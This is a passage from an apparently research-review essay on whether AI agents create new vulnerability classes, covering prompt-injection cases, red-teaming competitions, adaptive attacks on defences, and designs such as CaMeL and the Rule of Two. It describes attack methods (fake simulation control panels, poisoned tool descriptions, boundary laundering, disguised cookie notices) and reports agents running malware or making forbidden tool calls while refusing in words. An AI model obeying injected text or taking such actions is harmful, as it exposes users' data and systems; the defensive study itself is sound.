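- Cause: the cause is absent from a model used only for text.
- Reproduction: nobody can reproduce the flaw without an agent.
- Remedy: the remedies for older flaws fail against it.
- Catalogue: no existing catalogue entry covers it.

The cause test fits the idea that vulnerabilities in a class share a cause. But most attacks have several causes, and the result depends on which one the researcher chooses. On its own, the test also counts too many vulnerabilities as new. For example, a faulty password check on an agent's login page would count because a text-only model has no login page.

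The reproduction test excludes the password check, because the same fault could occur on any website. But someone using the test could still count a new consequence as a new flaw. A text-only model can't delete an email, for example, but it can make the same mistake that leads an agent to delete one.

The remedy test matters most to people defending a system, but they have to say which older flaws they are comparing against. Parameterised queries already fail to stop prompt injection in chatbots, so their failure in agents is not new. The test's result can also change over time. If someone invented a parameterised prompt, prompt injection would no longer count as new under this test, even though its cause would be the same.

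The catalogue test is the easiest to apply, but its result depends on the date. According to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy of the catalogue kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, a contributor submitted an entry on prompt injection in March 2023, but MITRE didn't publish it as CWE-1427 until November 2024. By this test, prompt injection stopped being new after those 20 months, even though the attack hadn't changed.

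### Six cases

The LlamaIndex flaw combines prompt injection with the old mistake of letting a program run any query it receives, and it doesn't need an agent. Parameterised queries wouldn't help, because the model writes the entire command, but restricting what the database can do is another long-established remedy.

The second case is in Strands Agents Tools, an Amazon toolkit for building agents. One of its tools lets an agent run commands on a computer if a person consents, but a prompt injection could bypass the consent step (CVE-2026-18733). GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists this August 2026 record among 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. A text-only chatbot can't run commands, so this flaw needs an agent. The record covers only versions before 0.8.0, which suggests that an ordinary software update fixed the flaw.

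Li and colleagues cite a one-click attack on OpenClaw (CVE-2026-25253) in which the model played no part. The flaw would therefore be an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability under Ma and colleagues' definition. It passes the cause test only because a text-only model has no surrounding software to attack.

A poisoned tool description passes the cause test more convincingly, because an agent can't use tools properly without taking guidance from their descriptions. Checking suppliers, an old remedy, helps but doesn't limit how far one tool's description can influence the use of another. It is unclear whether CWE covers this weakness, as MITRE warns that a different entry might be needed when a developer builds prompts from third-party sources that should not have been trusted.

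Whether poisoned memory fits an existing class depends on what the attacker plants. A stored instruction is still prompt injection, but a stored falsehood fits poorly under CWE-1427, the entry that covers prompt injection. Both can also affect a chatbot with a memory feature. Restricting who can write to a database is an old remedy, but an agent that takes notes on strangers' emails effectively lets strangers write to its memory.

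The email deletion starts with a mistake that a text-only model could also make, and a backup would undo the deletion. CWE's entry on failing to check a model's output might cover the mistake.

In the table, "yes" means that the case counts as new for agents under that test. The last column uses CWE 4.20.

| Case | Cause | Reproduction | Remedy | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex database flaw | No | No | No | No |
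| Strands consent bypass | Partly, because of the consent step | Yes | Probably not | No |
| OpenClaw one-click attack | Yes, but so would any ordinary software flaw | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Poisoned tool description | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Poisoned memory | Yes | No, if a chatbot can have memory | Partly | Possibly, for false facts |
| Email deletion without an attacker | No | Only the deletion | No | Probably not |

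### Which verdicts survive

The LlamaIndex flaw is not new to agents under any of the tests. The OpenClaw flaw is new only under the cause test, and the same reasoning would make every bug in an agent's software new. Both are real vulnerabilities, but neither supports the view that agents create a new class. The email deletion also does not seem new under any test, unless the deletion itself counts as the flaw.

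Whether the Strands flaw counts as new depends on the test. It is new if the test is whether the flaw needs an agent, but not if the test is whether CWE already covers it, since it falls under prompt injection there. People who use different tests can still agree completely about how the attack works.

Whether poisoned memory is a new class of vulnerability depends less on the word "class" than on whether a chatbot that saves notes counts as an agent. If it does, the vulnerability began with agents. Otherwise, agents inherited it from chatbots.

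The poisoned tool description is the strongest of the six cases for a new class. It passes the cause and reproduction tests. The catalogue test supports it least, because MITRE's warning applies to indirect prompt injection in general. Under a strict reading, CWE-1427 might not cover a hostile web page that misleads a summariser either. The catalogue test would then count that attack as new, although supporters of the amplification view regard it as the original weakness.

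## Whether tests of the model predict attacks on the agent

What counts as a new class is partly a matter of definition, but the two views also imply different test results. If agents only amplify a model's existing weaknesses, a model that resists attacks well in text should also resist them well as an agent. If agents have vulnerabilities of their own, some models that do well in text should do badly once they use tools or memory or interact with other agents.

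If the amplification view is right, attacks may succeed more often against agents, but the models should rank in roughly the same order of vulnerability as they do in text. Suppose attacks on one model succeed 1 per cent of the time in text and 5 per cent of the time when it runs an agent, while attacks on a second model succeed 2 per cent and 10 per cent of the time. Both models are five times as vulnerable when they run agents, but a company that chose the first because of its text results still chose the safer one. If the second model's rate as an agent were 3 per cent instead, the company would have chosen the more vulnerable one.

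Few studies directly compare tests of the model with attacks on the agent. Most either compare agents with one another or test how models respond to harmful requests from their own users, which is a different problem from prompt injection.

### Testing one step of an agent

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) argues that testers can learn a lot about an agent without building one. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to send it everything it needs each time. When an attack works by fooling the model, it therefore does so in a particular call, where the model received hostile text and produced the wrong output. A tester can recreate that call, which the paper calls a "threat snapshot", and try it on different models.

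In their notation, *m* is the model, C is the text it receives at a given step, and C(*a*) is the same text after an attacker has inserted an attack *a*. An attacker exploits an "LLM vulnerability" when the insertion changes the output:

```
m(C(a)) ≠ m(C)
```

Taken literally, this would count even a harmless change of wording, so each snapshot also has a rule that scores the output from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to the attacker's goal. In one example, a coding assistant reads a file of project rules where an attacker has inserted an instruction to include a malicious software package. The score depends on whether the model adds the package.

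This definition suits the amplification view because it locates the vulnerability in the model's response to text and leaves out flaws in the surrounding software. But a snapshot also includes a list of tools for the model, and some attacks are designed to make the model call one, so the test is not limited to text.

Bazinska and colleagues built ten snapshots, each with three levels of defence. In an online game, 947 people attacked seven models through these snapshots and produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers then ran the 210 strongest attacks against 34 models, five times at each level of defence, or 3,150 attempts per model.

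Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, both with reasoning switched on, meaning that they work through a problem in writing before answering. Reasoning helped most models, while size made little difference. GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the two most capable models on a separate index, came only 8th and 14th.

The most and least resistant models were much the same at every level of defence, but they changed depending on how the attack reached the model and whether it targeted the model's written answer or a tool call. Even within a single step, then, a model's resistance to one kind of attack only imperfectly predicts its resistance to another.

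Bazinska and colleagues assume that a model that is weak in a single step will also be weak over many steps. They show that every successful deception happens at some call, but not that a sample of calls predicts how often an agent will fail. If an attack needs the model to make three independent mistakes, each with a 50 per cent chance, it succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time. Conversely, a model that rarely fails in a single call may still be likely to fail somewhere in a long task, because each call gives the attacker another chance.

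A snapshot also doesn't measure how likely a poisoned document is to reach the model, as the researchers acknowledge. A tester looking at only one call could easily miss the slow contamination of a session, which Microsoft's red team found very effective.

### A competition to hijack agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition that Gray Swan held with AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tools such as email or online shopping, 15 involved coding, and eight had the agent operate a graphical interface.

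In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide that action from the user. In one, a fake marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3 per cent of the total, and hijacked every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

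Comparing these results with the threat snapshots roughly tests whether a model's performance on single steps predicts how agents behave. Claude 4.5 models did best in both studies. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked 14th on the snapshots, and 4.8 per cent of attacks against it succeeded in the competition, nearly ten times the rate for Opus 4.5. But Haiku 4.5 ranked above Sonnet 4.5 on the snapshots and did slightly worse in the competition, where 1.3 per cent of attacks succeeded against Haiku and 1.0 per cent against Sonnet, even though only Haiku had the advantage of reasoning there. The snapshots seem better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking models of similar strength.

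After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that the most widely transferable attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how many models follow instructions.

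One template worked with minimal changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models. It told the agent it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel for the simulation. No setting had more than 18 scenarios, so the template must have worked in at least two of the three settings. This supports the amplification view, because an attack that depended on a particular set of tools would be unlikely to carry over so easily.

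The setting still affected the results. Attacks succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time on agents with ordinary tools, 3.1 per cent on agents using graphical interfaces and 2.5 per cent on coding agents. Most models were weakest with ordinary tools, but attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often on graphical interfaces (16.2 per cent) than with ordinary tools (8.9 per cent). Only one attack strategy ranked among the three most successful in more than one setting.

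Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 varied even more by setting. In the tests, attackers often succeeded on a graphical interface but never in a coding environment. The two tests may also have differed in other ways, but a company choosing a model for a browser agent would learn little from the coding result.

The competition's rates don't estimate real-world risk, because participants could read the agent's earlier conversation, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and spread their efforts unevenly. The competition does show that results from one agent partly predict results from another. But neither it nor CAISI's earlier AgentDojo experiment gave the same hostile text to the same models without tools, so neither tested whether a model's results without tools predict attacks on the agent.

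Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a separate bounty for attacks on agents with the harnesses companies use in their products. These attacks test the model and its surrounding software together.

### Running malware for another agent

The best-known evidence against the prediction comes from Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, who tried to make agents install malware on a test machine. The malware gave the attacker remote control of the machine. They tested 18 models in three ways:

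- The attacker typed the malicious instructions into the agent's prompt. This worked on 17 models (94.4 per cent).
- The attacker hid the instructions as white text in a document that the agent retrieved for an innocent user. This worked on 15 models (83.3 per cent).
- One agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which could run it. This worked on all 18 models.

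Llama 4 resisted both the direct prompt and the poisoned document. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document. But all three ran the malware when another agent gave the command. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as trusted, which bypasses their usual safety checks.

The percentages show how many models failed at least once, not how often attacks succeeded. The researchers tried six versions of the prompt up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if any attempt worked. A model that fell for 5 per cent of attempts would still have about a 40 per cent chance of appearing to resist after 18 independent attempts. Three models resisted the document but ran the malware for another agent, and none did the reverse. If the route made no difference and each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of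 the time. The result suggests that the route matters, but convincing evidence would require success rates for each route.

The second agent may have run the malware because it trusted the first agent, or because it had less reason to be suspicious. It received the command without the document or the message designed to persuade the first agent, and its whole job was to carry out instructions. In either case, someone who tested only a single agent would have missed the problem.

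However, the agents in all three tests could run commands. The tests show that a model's resistance to one route of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to another, but they don't show that resistance in text fails to carry over to agents.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) comes closer to testing the prediction because it compares attacks on a model, GPT-OSS-20B, with attacks on a system of several agents that uses it. GPT-OSS-20B is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and examine its internals. Four user requests led the system to take 29 actions, which between them used every tool, agent and memory. Each action was recorded separately, so researchers can see where an attack takes effect. But with only one model, the study can't show whether models that are more vulnerable than others on their own are also more vulnerable as agents.

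### Refusing in words and acting anyway

More researchers have studied the related question of whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat also refuses to carry it out with tools. The user is the attacker in these tests, so they concern jailbreaks and misuse. They can still show whether a model's safety in text carries over to its actions.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named study above, describes two early tests from 2024. In BrowserART, an agent that used GPT-4o to operate a web browser attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people had reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. AgentHarm measured both refusals and completed harm, but not how often the two occurred together in the same run.

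Cartagena and Teixeira counted the cases in which a model refused a request in its final message but had already made a forbidden tool call. They gave six models mock tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and asked them to do things they shouldn't, such as exporting patients' records. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused 266 times but had made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79 per cent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in 7 per cent of its refusals. Even when the prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, the researchers found 219 such cases, with at least one from every model.

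Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look. The researchers scored the final message, after all tool calls had finished, so a model could have opened a record, realised what it contained and then refused to share it. They acknowledge that the order of events doesn't always show what happened. In a hospital, though, opening the record could already be a breach.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) instead gave five open-weight models matching requests in chat and with tools. The last column below includes only requests that the model had refused in chat.

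| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Harmful requests that led to an unsafe tool call | Requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |

Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen made nearly twice as many unsafe tool calls. Across the five models, the rank correlation between refusing in chat and avoiding unsafe calls is −0.1, or practically no relationship. It would be 1 if the models ranked in the same order in both settings. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but these results give no evidence that refusals in chat reliably predict safe tool use.

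Command R7B looks safest with tools largely because it rarely used them. It called a tool for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which avoided forbidden calls far more often than the other five models under an ordinary system prompt. It called no tools in 74 per cent of those runs. When the six models did call a tool, each avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. A ranking of agents can therefore reflect how readily they use tools as much as how well they judge requests.

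### What the presence of tools changes

Gupta and colleagues reworded the requests and added tools, so they can't tell which change caused the difference. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated several of these changes in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm's harmful requests, keeping the requests the same and varying only the instructions and tools around them.

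In ordinary chat, Llama 3.1 8B refused 94 per cent of the requests. When the system prompt described it as an agent but gave it no tools, it refused 96 per cent. When the researchers gave it a list of tools but told it to reply in words, it refused between 40 and 55 per cent, depending on the system prompt. When they told it to use the tools, it refused only 10 per cent.

All eight models refused less often when instructed to use tools than in ordinary chat, with refusal rates falling by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Just telling a model that it was an agent made little consistent difference, but showing it the tools did.

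The models still recognised harmful requests. Rodríguez and colleagues could detect from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, but when tools were present, the signal had to be much stronger before the model refused. Similarly, five of the models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway.

In seven of the models, the researchers also switched off the neurons that contributed most to recognising harm in each setting. Switching off the neurons for one setting disrupted recognition more in that setting than in the other. Models therefore seem to process harmful requests in a partly different way when they have tools. Supporters of the new-class view could treat this as evidence of a separate cause, but supporters of the amplification view could reply that the underlying failure, recognising harm without refusing, also occurs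 in chat.

The models also ranked differently with tools than in chat, with a rank correlation between the two sets of refusal rates of only about 0.24. However, seven of the eight models refused at least 89 per cent of requests in chat, so most of the chat scores were close together. A harder chat test might predict behaviour with tools better, so the low correlation doesn't prove that text tests are useless.

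### The problem of chat-based training

A gap in safety between chat and tool use could come from uneven training rather than from a new weakness created by tools. Gupta and colleagues note that developers train and test safety overwhelmingly on text. If nearly every refusal in a model's training is a written reply, the model may learn to write refusals without learning to withhold tool calls. The gap could then disappear if developers trained both equally.

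The same problem affects tests of prompt injection. A developer may have trained a model on thousands of attacks in web pages but few in messages from other agents. If the model then resists attacks from other agents less well, the cause could be that it had fewer training examples of them.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether training in text carries over to tool calls. They gave seven open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages. When a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn about a third of the time. They then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. None of the examples contained a tool call.

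Safety training in text, without any examples of tool use, reduced three models' tool calls for harmful requests by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points. The models still used the tool for at least 94.9 per cent of harmless requests. Safety training in text can therefore protect an agent, which suggests that chat and tool use share at least part of the same mechanism. This is some of the best evidence for the amplification view's prediction.

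The evidence is preliminary, because the researchers trained each model only once. The three models still made some harmful calls. The training damaged ordinary tool use in the other four, so a fall in their harmful calls could just mean that they had become worse at using tools. The tool only fetched pages, and the results might differ for one that sends money.

Counting tool calls alone can also make a model look safer than it is. Mistral 7B called the tool for only 7.8 per cent of harmful requests, but it often answered from its training data instead. Altogether, 67.2 per cent of its responses were harmful.

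### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out whether the gap comes from training, researchers would have to vary the training as well as the setting. Nawal and colleagues propose comparing models given equal amounts of training on written refusals, withheld tool calls, or both. Researchers could test these models under the conditions Rodríguez and colleagues used, which change one feature of the setting at a time.

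Researchers could start with several open-weight models and make four copies of each. One copy would receive no additional safety training. The other three would receive the same number of training examples, with one copy given only text examples, one given only examples involving tools, and one given half of each. The researchers would need to repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

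A model without tools can't forward an email, so a text-only test of prompt injection has to judge what the model writes. In the example of the accounts clerk, researchers could give the model the poisoned email and ask it what the clerk should do next. The attack succeeds in text if the model writes that the clerk should send the invoices to the attacker's address, and against the agent if the agent sends them. Attackers should have the same number of attempts in each setting and be free to adapt their attacks, since an attack designed for one setting could make the other look safer.

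Suppose attacks succeed 4 per cent of the time in text and 12 per cent against the agent before the training. If both rates fall to 1 per cent in the copy trained on both settings, uneven training probably explains most of the original gap. If the text rate falls to 1 per cent but the agent rate falls only to 8 per cent, something about acting still makes the attack easier.

Closing the gap wouldn't prove a shared cause, because training can also suppress a weakness that has its own cause. The copies trained in only one way are more informative. If training in text and training with tools protect the model about equally well, both in text and as an agent, the two settings probably share a cause. If each kind of training helps only in its own setting, separate causes become more likely.

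Researchers would also have to measure how well each copy does ordinary work, since an agent that never uses its tools can't misuse them. They would need about 430 independent attempts in each condition to distinguish between attack success rates of 5 and 10 per cent, at the usual 80 per cent power and 5 per cent significance level. Repeating the same attack 430 times wouldn't be enough, because the results would show only how the models respond to that attack.

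The researchers could then test the same copies with stored memory or with requests from a second agent. If a model refuses a command from a user but runs it for another agent, they would have to ask again whether its training had included enough messages from agents. But training can't solve every such problem. In the earlier example of the shop, the orchestrator receives a false report that the finance manager has approved a refund. If it can't check the approval, a true report and a false one can look identical. Training could teach it to reject all such reports, but not to tell true ones from false ones.

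## Whether the same defences work for models and agents

If agents fail because their models confuse instructions with data, a model that resists this confusion should make an agent safer without any other change. If agents repeat old software mistakes, the controls that programmers already use should contain them. A vulnerability with a different cause should remain even when both remedies are in place.

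### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of those defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero.

Their automated attacks run in a loop. A program proposes hostile texts, tries them against the defence, scores how close each came to the goal and uses the scores to write better ones. In one version, a language model rewrites the most successful texts. In another, reinforcement learning trains the model that writes the attacks. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

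| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that mark where text came from or repeat the user's task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| A safety prompt optimised against known attacks | RPO | 96–98% |
| Extra training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate model that flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
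| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, and the other ten defences were tested against prompt injection. MetaSecAlign held the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 2 per cent.

Attackers can adapt to a defence such as MELON, which runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a request only to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from hostile text rather than the user. The automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. The rate rose to 95 per cent when the attacker did know and added an instruction to ignore the injected text during a summary.

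According to one text that got past a detector, company policy required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain tracking file. This looks like an ordinary office rule, and a careful human assistant who didn't know the company's policies might have obeyed it.

These rates show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but they don't measure how often real attackers do. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and gave the automated attacks the detectors' confidence scores. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

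Some of the defences failed in tests without an agent. In the StruQ test, an attacker only had to make a model print a set phrase, and in the Data Sentinel test, only to switch it from one text-sorting task to another. Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign failed in tests on agents with tools. The study wasn't designed to compare the two settings, but defences failed in both, which fits the view that agents amplify the known weaknesses of language models.

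### What better models have changed

Models have improved since then. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) turned each AgentDojo setting into a team in which an orchestrator assigns work to two to four specialist agents. They ran 949 attacks on teams built with each of five models. Without outside defences, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Changing the model made the whole team safer, as the amplification view predicts.

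However, the attacks came from a fixed set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may not hold against attackers who adapt. A low attack success rate can also have causes other than robustness. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's rate was 2.1 per cent, but it completed only 28 per cent of ordinary tasks, so it may often have been too weak to carry out the attacker's task.

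Filters that look for hostile text can also work less well in an agent than in a chatbot, even if they are equally accurate. Li and colleagues point out that most of what an agent reads is harmless, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones. For example, if an agent reads a million documents, 100 of them hostile, a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless documents will raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If the agent discards every flagged document, it loses thousands that it may need, and if it asks a person about each one, it saves little work.

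### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, treats language models as untrusted components inside a secure program, according to Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025). It doesn't try to stop the model from being fooled. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL builds on his 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text.

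Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, illustrate the approach with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The assistant writes a short program along these lines:

```
schedule = read_calendar("today")
message = ask_model("Set this out as a list", schedule)
send_email(to="John Doe", body=message)
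```

In CaMeL, a planning model writes this program after reading only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions. The model hasn't read the calendar, so a hostile meeting invitation can't affect the program. An interpreter, which is conventional software, then runs the program line by line.

The first line fetches the calendar and stores it as *schedule*. The second has another model format the schedule and stores the result as *message*. That model may follow an instruction hidden in an invitation, but it has no tools, so it can only return text. Before the third line sends the email, the interpreter checks where the contents of *message* came from and whether the user's security policies allow John to receive them.

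If the hidden text contains an instruction to forward every invoice to an attacker, nothing happens, because the program has no line that does so. Outside data can determine which planned branch the program takes but can't add a new one, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity. Rewording the attack doesn't help, just as it doesn't help against a parameterised query.

The attacker can still change the schedule that John receives. The same problem could be more expensive for an accounts agent whose program reads a bank account number from an invoice and pays that account. The model that reads the invoice might return the attacker's number, and the program would pay it without departing from the plan. A policy that allows payments only to approved accounts would stop this, if someone had written it and kept the list correct.

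CaMeL's main drawback is that its planner must write the plan before it sees any data. If the calendar entry says only "see attached file", an ordinary agent can open the file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for that step. It also cannot simply carry out a request such as "do what this email asks", because the steps are in the email, which is untrusted.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for a team of agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. The researchers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to handle results it can't see.

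### Protected agents that instruct one another

CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent doesn't automatically extend to a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants. In the applicant database, they hid an instruction to email the information to an outside address.

The orchestrator and the agent that read the database both treated the hidden text as data, so neither changed its plan. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as an instruction from its user, and its planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

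The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They also prove that any team of agents can fail this way if it has a tool that returns untrusted text and its agents are flexible enough to use one result in a later request.

The multi-CaMeL defence splits each request between agents into two parts, an instruction and any values obtained from tools. The receiving agent's planner sees only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that includes tool output. Like a parameterised query, this separates trusted from untrusted text, but it does so between agents and not inside a model.

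| Defence | Average attack success rate across five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

All the attacks that still succeeded when CaMeL was applied to each agent involved boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped them, but lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

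The guarantee covers teams arranged as a hierarchy, not agents that share memory or message one another freely. The current interpreter can also miss some indirect ways untrusted data affects a value. Multi-CaMeL doesn't establish whether a report is true, so the shop in the earlier example would still have to check who approved a refund.

### Agents that operate a screen

Planning in advance is much harder for an agent that operates a screen, because the plan has to allow for pop-ups, slow pages and buttons in unexpected places. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL for such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Plans for AgentDojo's tasks averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while plans for operating a screen averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches.

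The researchers tested their design on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. With the defence, the model completed 57 per cent of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 28 per cent in a single attempt. On another set of tasks, the defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one. Fides, a related system that plans one step at a time, used 29.6 times as many.

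An attacker can also exploit the branches in a plan. A sensible plan for browsing the web includes closing any cookie notice that appears, so Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. This attack, which the researchers call "branch steering", tricks the agent into taking a branch that is already in the plan, without adding any steps.

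A security policy is difficult to apply to clicks because the same click might close a notice or make a purchase, depending on what is under the pointer. One tested defence checked the screen against the page's underlying code, and another used a second model to confirm each choice. Some fake notices got past the first check, and an advertisement with specially altered pixels got past both.

Branch steering can therefore still work despite a defence that stops outside text from adding instructions. It isn't clearly a new vulnerability, since disguised buttons fool people too.

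### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable security with current language models. They recommend limiting what agents can do, so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns for building such agents, and CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

| Pattern | How it works | What it costs | What an attacker can still do |
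|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't handle requests that the developer didn't foresee | Trick the model into picking the wrong permitted action, if hostile text is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads outside data | Later steps can't depend on what the agent finds | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
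| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The task has to divide into independent pieces | Get a wrong answer about the hostile document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside text | The planner can't use the content of that text in its reasoning | Falsify the text that the second model returns |
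| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | The agent can't revise the program | Falsify data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The reply can't take account of details in the request | Hide an injection in the data used for the reply |

The strength of these guarantees depends on the tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. An injection can't add a third command, but it can make the assistant search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The map-reduce pattern would limit the damage, because the model that reads each file can answer only yes or no about that file and so can't name another.

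Several of the patterns also suit systems that take almost no actions. The researchers apply map-reduce to screening CVs and context minimisation to a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Developers can therefore also use defences outside the model to protect a text-only application.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test, based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. It lists three properties:

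- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's rule is that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties unless a person approves its actions or the developer has another reliable way to check them. The third property is broader than the trifecta's third, which covers only sending data out, so the rule also applies to an agent that might delete files or make payments.

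An email assistant normally has all three properties. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or require approval before it writes to anyone new, but each restriction makes it less useful. An accounts assistant that can't read messages from unknown senders can't process a new supplier's first invoice, and one without access to the mailbox can't do the job. Limiting the assistant to trusted senders also fails if a colleague forwards a hostile email and the assistant treats the whole message as trusted.

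The rule aims to prevent only the most serious results of prompt injection. Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers. The agent that deleted 680 emails instead of 20 in Anthropic's example could have done so without breaking the rule, since it needed only access to the mailbox, permission to delete and an instruction from its user.

User approval has limits as well. Meta warns that a user may confirm an action without thinking. Li and colleagues expect this to happen more when an agent asks often, so they suggest asking only when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold the user has chosen. This reduces interruptions, but the protection then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

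### Permissions for an unpredictable task

Least privilege is an older rule that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among eight principles of secure design in 1975. It works well when a programmer knows the task in advance. For example, a program that prints invoices needs only to read invoices and use a printer, so an administrator can deny it all other access.

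An agent told to clear a backlog of invoices may need the mailbox, a supplier's website or the contract archive, depending on what it finds. If it has too few permissions, it stops halfway through, but giving it every permission it might need includes access that most tasks don't require and that an attacker could use. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that fixed access rules quickly become inadequate because agents change their plans as they learn new facts.

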